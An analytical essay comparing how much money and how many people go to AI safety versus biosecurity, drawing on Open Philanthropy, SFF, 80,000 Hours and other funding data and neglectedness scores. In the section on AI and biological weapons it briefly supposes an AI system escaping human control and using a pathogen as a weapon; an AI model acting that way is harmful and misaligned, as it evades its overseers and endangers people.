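By February 2024 Open Philanthropy had given $191 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, according to a reader who checked its grants database. The reader was commenting on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* (2024), a study by C.K. under contract to Open Philanthropy. For AI, Open Philanthropy listed more than 240 grants worth over $370 million on a web page that was still up in November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a weaker source because it is machine-written, gives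 a lower total of about $336 million. It also estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on catastrophic risks, favours AI much more heavily. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) categorised the 89 organisations the fund recommended that year and estimated that 86% of the money went to AI and 7.5% to biosecurity.

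| Period | Funder | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Effective altruist donors | $40 million | $41 million |
| All years to February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | | $191 million |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | About $50 million | |
| All years to November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Over $370 million | |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29.4 million | $2.6 million |

The dates of Open Philanthropy's running totals for biosecurity and AI may be up to 21 months apart. If it gave biosecurity another $40 million a year in that time, the biosecurity total would have reached about $260 million, and the AI total would be about 1.4 times that. At SFF in 2025, AI received 11 times as much as biosecurity.

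The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor for a few months in 2022, until both collapsed that November. It had distributed $132 million across all its causes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. In one forecast, the fund and Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes would each have given $200 million in 2023, so the collapse removed about half of their expected combined giving. Open Philanthropy had to consider filling the gaps while its own assets were recovering from a 50% fall.

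### Whether biosecurity lost money to AI

The most direct evidence comes from *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which combined the grants databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, SFF and EA Funds, a group of smaller grantmaking funds, then removed duplicate grants and adjusted for inflation. One reader suspected that AI had taken most of the longtermist money and left only "breadcrumbs" for pandemics. The compiler checked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other longtermist areas was about the same as over the previous five years or so. On this evidence, the extra money for AI was either new or came from causes outside longtermism, such as global health.

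C.K.'s study gives some independent evidence that biosecurity funding did not collapse. It estimated that effective altruist donors supplied about 4% of the roughly $1 billion that philanthropists spend on biosecurity each year, or about $40 million, almost the same as in 2019. C.K. thought the study's figures were probably right to within a factor of two or three, so funding could still have risen or fallen a lot.

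The compiler called the check "super quick", and it covered only Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's database may have been missing as much as half of its 2025 grants for catastrophic risks, so the finding is more reliable for earlier years. Another reader found the finding hard to reconcile with the decline of several well-known research groups. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had cut its staff heavily, and two other groups that study catastrophic risks had shrunk. The Future of Humanity Institute had closed, though not explicitly for lack of money. The compiler replied that the check left out SFF and EA Funds.

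SFF may explain part of the difference. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the fund used to support a wider range of work, including work on nuclear war and on resilience to all kinds of disasters. In 2025 it gave an estimated $161,000, or about 0.5% of its total, to work on catastrophic risks other than AI and biological risks. If AI displaced other funding at SFF, it most clearly displaced funding for these other risks. The analysis has no comparable figures for earlier years, so it can't show whether SFF's biosecurity funding also fell.

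AI safety funding did not grow steadily either. Another reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024. If grants to the other longtermist areas stayed level, AI grants must have fallen, and the growth must have come earlier or in 2025. Longterm Wiki's estimate of $50 million for 2024 would fit this pattern, since it is not much more than AI received from all effective altruist donors in 2019.

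A cause's share of a funder's budget can fall even if its funding doesn't. Suppose a funder gives $40 million each to two causes, then doubles its budget and gives $120 million to one and $40 million to the other. The second cause's share has fallen from a half to a quarter, and it receives $40 million less than it would have under the original split. The record of AI and biosecurity funding looks more like this than like a transfer from biosecurity to AI. Whether biosecurity should have received more of the new money depends on where the next dollar would have done more good, which can't be determined from grant totals.

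Growth of this kind is easiest while a funder's budget is rising. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its annual giving to more than $750 million in 2023, and gave over $1 billion in 2025. But in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders needed to give away their fortune as planned. Once it reaches that level, any further increase in AI funding will have to come from other causes or from new donors. Money could therefore move from other causes to AI later, although the record to 2025 does not show such a transfer.

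Some shifts also don't show up in grant totals. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* describes many past grantees that had moved mainly or entirely into AI in the previous year or two. If a funder gives the same amount to an organisation that used to study several dangers and now studies only AI, the other subjects lose researchers but the grant total doesn't change. To catch such changes, the analysis classified each organisation by its work over the last two years rather than by its original purpose.

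Individuals also moved to AI safety, including Karnofsky, who left the day-to-day running of Open Philanthropy to work on it. But many people who entered the field would not otherwise have worked on pandemics. Neel Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours advised, was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads its interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally. His move added to AI safety without drawing from biosecurity, though one career is little evidence about the rest.

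### How many people work on AI safety

Longtermist grants account for only part of the effort in either field. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, a review of how 80,000 Hours has chosen its priorities, co-founder Benjamin Todd compares the two fields as a whole. He estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend) and control (putting safeguards in place in case they don't).

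The figure is based on a 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese, who counted about 600 technical researchers and 500 non-technical ones. Research on alignment and control is mainly technical, so 600 may be closer to what Todd describes, while 1,100 is the better figure for AI safety as a whole. At the end of 2016, the field's main technical groups had roughly a dozen people between them, so the technical workforce has grown about fiftyfold.

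Todd's chart of spending in the 80,000 Hours version of the article shows $1 billion a year for AI alignment and control, which he describes in his notes as a deliberately high order-of-magnitude estimate. Estimates based on headcount are lower. At AI Impacts' 2017 estimate of $300,000 a year for a safety researcher in industry, 1,100 people would cost $330 million. If the average were $100,000, because many of them work at non-profits and universities, the total would be $110 million. Salaries and computing may cost much more now than in 2017, so Todd's estimate could still be right, but it seems near the top of the plausible range.

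The chart counts only government money and grants, so it leaves out what companies pay their own safety researchers. If companies spent $1 billion a year on such work on top of Todd's $1 billion, AI safety's neglectedness score would fall by 0.6 points. That is small compared with the several points the field has already dropped. The roughly $6.6 million spent in 2016 scored 8.4, while $330 million scores 5.0 and $1 billion scores 4.0.

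### How much goes to the worst pandemics

Todd puts philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention in general at $1 billion a year, and spending from all sources on reducing the chance of worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. Only the part of the philanthropic money that goes toward worst-case pandemics belongs in the second figure.

The $1 billion comes from C.K.'s study, which gave a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. C.K. defined biosecurity loosely, as work to prevent disease outbreaks or limit their effects, and spent no more than 40 hours on the research. These were the largest funders:

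| Funder | Estimated annual biosecurity spending |
|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | $370 million |
| Gates Foundation | $330 million |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | $180 million |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | $110 million |

Together these four account for $990 million, almost all of C.K.'s best guess. Some of the money may be counted twice, since CEPI, which funds vaccine development, receives money from both Gates and Wellcome. CEPI also receives government money, which is not philanthropy. C.K. ranked Open Philanthropy somewhere between fourth and eighth.

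Most of the $1 billion goes to tracking infectious diseases, studying how they cause illness, developing vaccines and dealing with drug resistance. C.K. estimated that about 4% goes to the areas that matter most for catastrophic biological risks, and thought that effective altruist donors probably supply more than 80% of the philanthropic money aimed specifically at those risks. C.K. found no philanthropic funding from outside that community for improved protective equipment or for far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

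Specialist groups therefore depend on one funder. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations* estimates that Open Philanthropy has supplied about 65% of the identified funding for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 82% for Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on masks and clean air, and nearly all for SecureBio, which develops early warning systems. A field with $1 billion in philanthropic funding could still lose much of its work on the worst pandemics if Open Philanthropy withdrew its support.

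Todd's upper limit of $10 billion comes from Gregory Lewis, whose estimate he cites as $1–10 billion. 80,000 Hours elsewhere gives $1 billion. In his notes, Todd also says he thinks that probably less than $100 million a year goes to the efforts that seem most effective against worst-case pandemics.

His example is the work on mirror life, which differs greatly from ordinary biosecurity. The molecules that make up living things have a handedness, like gloves, and scientists may one day be able to build bacteria from mirror-image versions of them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators. Several of the 38 had been working towards creating them. Persuading researchers to abandon a dangerous project before it succeeds costs far less than a national biodefence programme, and hardly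 any of the $130 billion the world spends each year on disease outbreaks pays for such work.

These estimates give different answers about which field is more neglected:

| | $10 billion for pandemics | $1 billion for pandemics | $100 million for pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for AI safety | AI, by a factor of 10 | Level | Pandemics, by a factor of 10 |
| $330 million for AI safety | AI, by a factor of 30 | AI, by a factor of 3 | Pandemics, by a factor of 3.3 |

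In 2016 AI safety received less than $7 million, which made it more neglected than biosecurity on any reasonable estimate of biosecurity spending. Which field is more neglected now depends on the estimate used. However, the right-hand column makes AI safety look less neglected by comparison, because it counts only the best-aimed work on pandemics but all the work on AI safety. A matching figure for AI safety would leave out research that is unlikely to prevent a loss of control. If only a tenth of the $1 billion spent on AI safety were well aimed, the comparable figure for each field would be $100 million.

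C.K. doubted that totals like these reveal much about particular projects. Monitoring wastewater may work well against an engineered virus in a country that treats its sewage and badly in one that doesn't, regardless of how much the world spends on it. The reader who looked up Open Philanthropy's $191 million went further and asked why Open Philanthropy still wanted to know how much others were spending. The reader argued that neglectedness may help a funder find a promising field, but that after so many grants, Open Philanthropy should be measuring how much good its next one would do.

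### Public money since 2019

Governments still provide most of the money for biosecurity. 80,000 Hours estimates that US biodefence spending grew from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, a rise of 59%, or nearly 7% a year, before adjusting for inflation. C.K. put the 2023 figure at $24.3 billion. If the three figures use the same definition, almost three quarters of the increase came in the first four years, which included the worst of COVID-19, and growth has slowed since.

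On the rubric, the whole increase lowers biosecurity's neglectedness score by only 0.4 points, while AI safety's score has fallen by at least 3.4 points since 2016. The gap has therefore narrowed because AI safety grew, not because governments neglected biosecurity more.

A change in what the money buys may matter more than the total spent. The 2026 federal budget includes funds to develop a Biothreat Radar Detection System, which SecureBio believes could provide reliable early detection across the United States if designed well. Most outbreaks are detected when people fall ill, so a virus that spread without symptoms for months could infect much of the population before anyone noticed. SecureBio sequences all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater or nasal swabs and looks for sequences that are becoming more common or show signs of engineering. This method needs no prior knowledge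 of the pathogen, so it could help against the engineered pandemics that worry longtermists most. Britain is piloting a related system that analyses data from diagnostic laboratories.

80,000 Hours expects foreign aid to decline because of cuts at the US Agency for International Development, one of the agencies included in the Biden administration's request for pandemic preparedness funding. These cuts could weaken outbreak detection in poorer countries even while the domestic biodefence budget grows.

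Some of the remaining gaps are too large for philanthropists to fill. Blueprint Biosecurity has estimated that maintaining enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers for 20 years would cost about $50 billion. That is $2.5 billion a year, which is two and a half times what philanthropists spend on biosecurity but only about 9% of the US biodefence budget. Donors can pay for better designs and for advocacy, but governments would have to buy the stockpile. In 2014, GiveWell reached much the same conclusion about the roles of donors and governments.

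### New funders for AI safety

In 2016 Karnofsky could name only one other private funder of AI safety on a similar scale to Open Philanthropy. The list is now much longer. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of donations last updated in August 2026, draws on records from funders including the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Not all of their money goes to AI safety, but a government body and a foundation tied to an AI company are new kinds of donor for the field.

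The arrival of new donors weakens Karnofsky's 2016 argument that philanthropists in particular neglected AI. Todd still thinks that far too few people work on AI risks, but a funder can no longer assume that a good AI safety project will fail without its money. It has to ask whether another donor would pay, as it would for a biosecurity project.

AI companies have begun to fund biosecurity as well. OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company founded in 2025 to develop defences against biological threats that AI makes worse. The investment is nearly six times what SFF gave to biosecurity that year. But investors expect a return, so they may avoid work that no customer will buy.

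### How 80,000 Hours ranks them now

In the version of his article that 80,000 Hours published, Todd ranks losing control of advanced AI as the most pressing problem, followed by the use of AI to concentrate power and then engineered pandemics. He describes the three as nearly tied.

80,000 Hours similarly describes pandemics as "somewhat less pressing" than threats from advanced AI, but probably not massively so. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that AI safety is still the more neglected field, even though interest in it has grown quickly since 2023. Pandemic risk is more tractable, because biosecurity has established institutions and a mature science, and its experts agree on several measures that would very likely reduce the risk. AI safety has competing schools of thought and few points of general agreement.

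Todd's largest spending figures are hard to reconcile with a near tie between AI safety and biosecurity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' and specialists' median estimates of the chance that a biological event causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. A survey of AI researchers gave a median of more than 5% for an extremely bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, and Todd considers 5% too low. The two studies asked different people about different outcomes, but at face value their estimates make AI at least five times as important as biosecurity.

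If pandemics also receive ten times as much money as AI safety, as the chart suggests, then AI leads by a factor of at least 50 before tractability is considered, and pandemics would have to be that much more tractable to match it. If pandemics instead receive $100 million, the narrow figure, and AI receives $1 billion, pandemics lead by a factor of two. Todd's ranking makes more sense if he gives weight to the narrow figure, or if he suspects, as 80,000 Hours does in general, that the true differences between problems are smaller than the calculated ones.

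Separating loss of control from the concentration of power also changes the comparison. Todd estimates that only tens of people work directly on preventing a company, government or individual from using AI to seize power. On the rubric's staff scale, a field of 30 people scores 9.0 and a field of 1,100 scores 5.9, so this danger scores about 3 points higher for neglectedness than AI safety as a whole.

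Given AI safety's growth, Todd also asks whether some stranger problems are now where AI safety was in 2015. He suggests the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that people gradually lose influence in an economy run by AI, even if every system does what its users want. He thinks the right person might have more impact on one of these than on any of the top three. This is the same search for uncrowded problems that once drew attention to AI, and these too may be neglected for a good reason. Todd himself says there are no convincing proposals for preventing the gradual loss of influence.

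### The case that biosecurity is now more neglected

Arguments for biosecurity usually concern part of the field rather than its whole budget. *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* focuses on how people enter the field. It calls for more talks, courses and research mentorship on four kinds of defence: protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation in buildings, early warning systems that work for any pathogen, and rapidly developed medicines. It lists a handful of programmes on the overlap between AI and biology, but only one field-building programme devoted only to biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub.

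A shortage of training programmes is a different kind of neglect from a shortage of money. A government can add billions to a biodefence budget without producing many people who want to work on worst-case pandemics. A small donor can also do something about a shortage of training programmes, as AI safety's growth from a dozen technical researchers to 600 suggests. However, this comparison may overstate the effect of training programmes, because much of AI safety's growth came while AI itself was advancing rapidly and attracting talented people. Biosecurity may not get the same help.

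C.K. thought that effective altruists might be overlooking opportunities because they pay too little attention to what the rest of the field funds. One reader of C.K.'s study disagreed, arguing that a field with many funders is less likely to leave a good opportunity unfunded. C.K. replied that this holds only if the funders look for opportunities in different areas. Most other funders concentrate on natural outbreaks of diseases like influenza, while effective altruists concentrate on highly lethal engineered ones, and many possible threats fall between the two.

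The case that AI safety is neglected rests partly on what AI companies spend. Todd contrasts the 1,000 or so people working on alignment and control with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest each year in more powerful systems. That investment bears on the problem's importance, not its neglectedness, so the contrast can make AI safety seem more neglected than a count of safety researchers would. Biosecurity has no equivalent, because nobody invests on that scale in making pathogens more dangerous.

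### AI systems that could help make biological weapons

Some work on catastrophic risks belongs to both biosecurity and AI safety. 80,000 Hours reports that AI models outperform most expert virologists on a test about complex laboratory protocols. With general-purpose models, a less skilled person could get advice that once required years of training. Specialised models trained on large protein databases can propose changes that give a protein particular properties. For now these mostly help people who are already highly skilled, but they could make the most capable attackers more dangerous. An AI system that had escaped human control might also use a pathogen as a weapon.

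Grantmakers have to decide how to classify projects that address both AI and biological risk. C.K. believed that donors usually record work on the misuse of AI as AI safety, often without saying so, which makes the money hard to find among biosecurity grants. C.K. guessed that philanthropists spend between $1 million and $10 million a year on work that explicitly addresses AI's contribution to biological risk, most of it from effective altruist funders. C.K. counted much of this within the 4% of biosecurity philanthropy, or $40 million, that goes to catastrophic risks. If the true figure is $10 million and all of it is part of that $40 million, reclassifying it as AI safety would cut specialist biosecurity funding by a quarter but add only 3% to the $330 million spent on AI safety.

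*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows the same imbalance, with $2.3 million to $2.9 million going to biosecurity (a spread of 24% around the average) and $28.2 million to $30.6 million going to AI (a spread of 8%). It assigned each organisation up to two causes. The minimum for a cause includes only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it, while the maximum adds the full grant of every organisation that did some work on it. Across all causes, the maximums add up to $36.7 million, about $2.5 million more than the fund gave away, because each grant to an organisation with two causes counts twice.

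Grants to SecureBio are hard to classify as either biosecurity or AI safety. SecureBio monitors wastewater for new pathogens, which is plainly biosecurity, but it also created the Virology Capabilities Test, which major AI companies use to check their models before release. A grant could pay for either, and the donor may not specify which. *Trace* relies mostly on AI to assign each donation to a cause and warns that the labels may be wrong.

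These errors are small when comparing AI with biosecurity. Moving $10 million out of a $40 million total changes a neglectedness score by 0.25 points, much less than choosing between $100 million and $10 billion for pandemics changes it. The errors matter more when judging whether biosecurity is gaining or losing money. If a funder keeps its biosecurity grants level but shifts a quarter of them from masks and air disinfection to testing AI models, the total will look stable even though physical defences have lost that funding.

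How people classify the danger has a larger effect than how they classify the grants. Ord estimates the risk at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, a ratio of three to one. If a third of the pandemic risk comes from attackers who need AI's help, counting that third as AI risk changes the estimates to 11.1% for AI and 2.2% for pandemics. The ratio rises to five to one, although the total risk is unchanged.

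The spending on AI-enabled pandemics would then have to be reclassified too, but much of it can't be. 80,000 Hours recommends two measures that AI developers can take: training models not to produce dangerous sequences and restricting access to the most powerful biological models. It also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA. Respirators would protect people whether or not the attacker had used AI. A scorer who counts AI-enabled pandemics as an AI risk, but leaves the money for DNA screening and respirators under biosecurity, makes AI look both more important and more neglected than it is.
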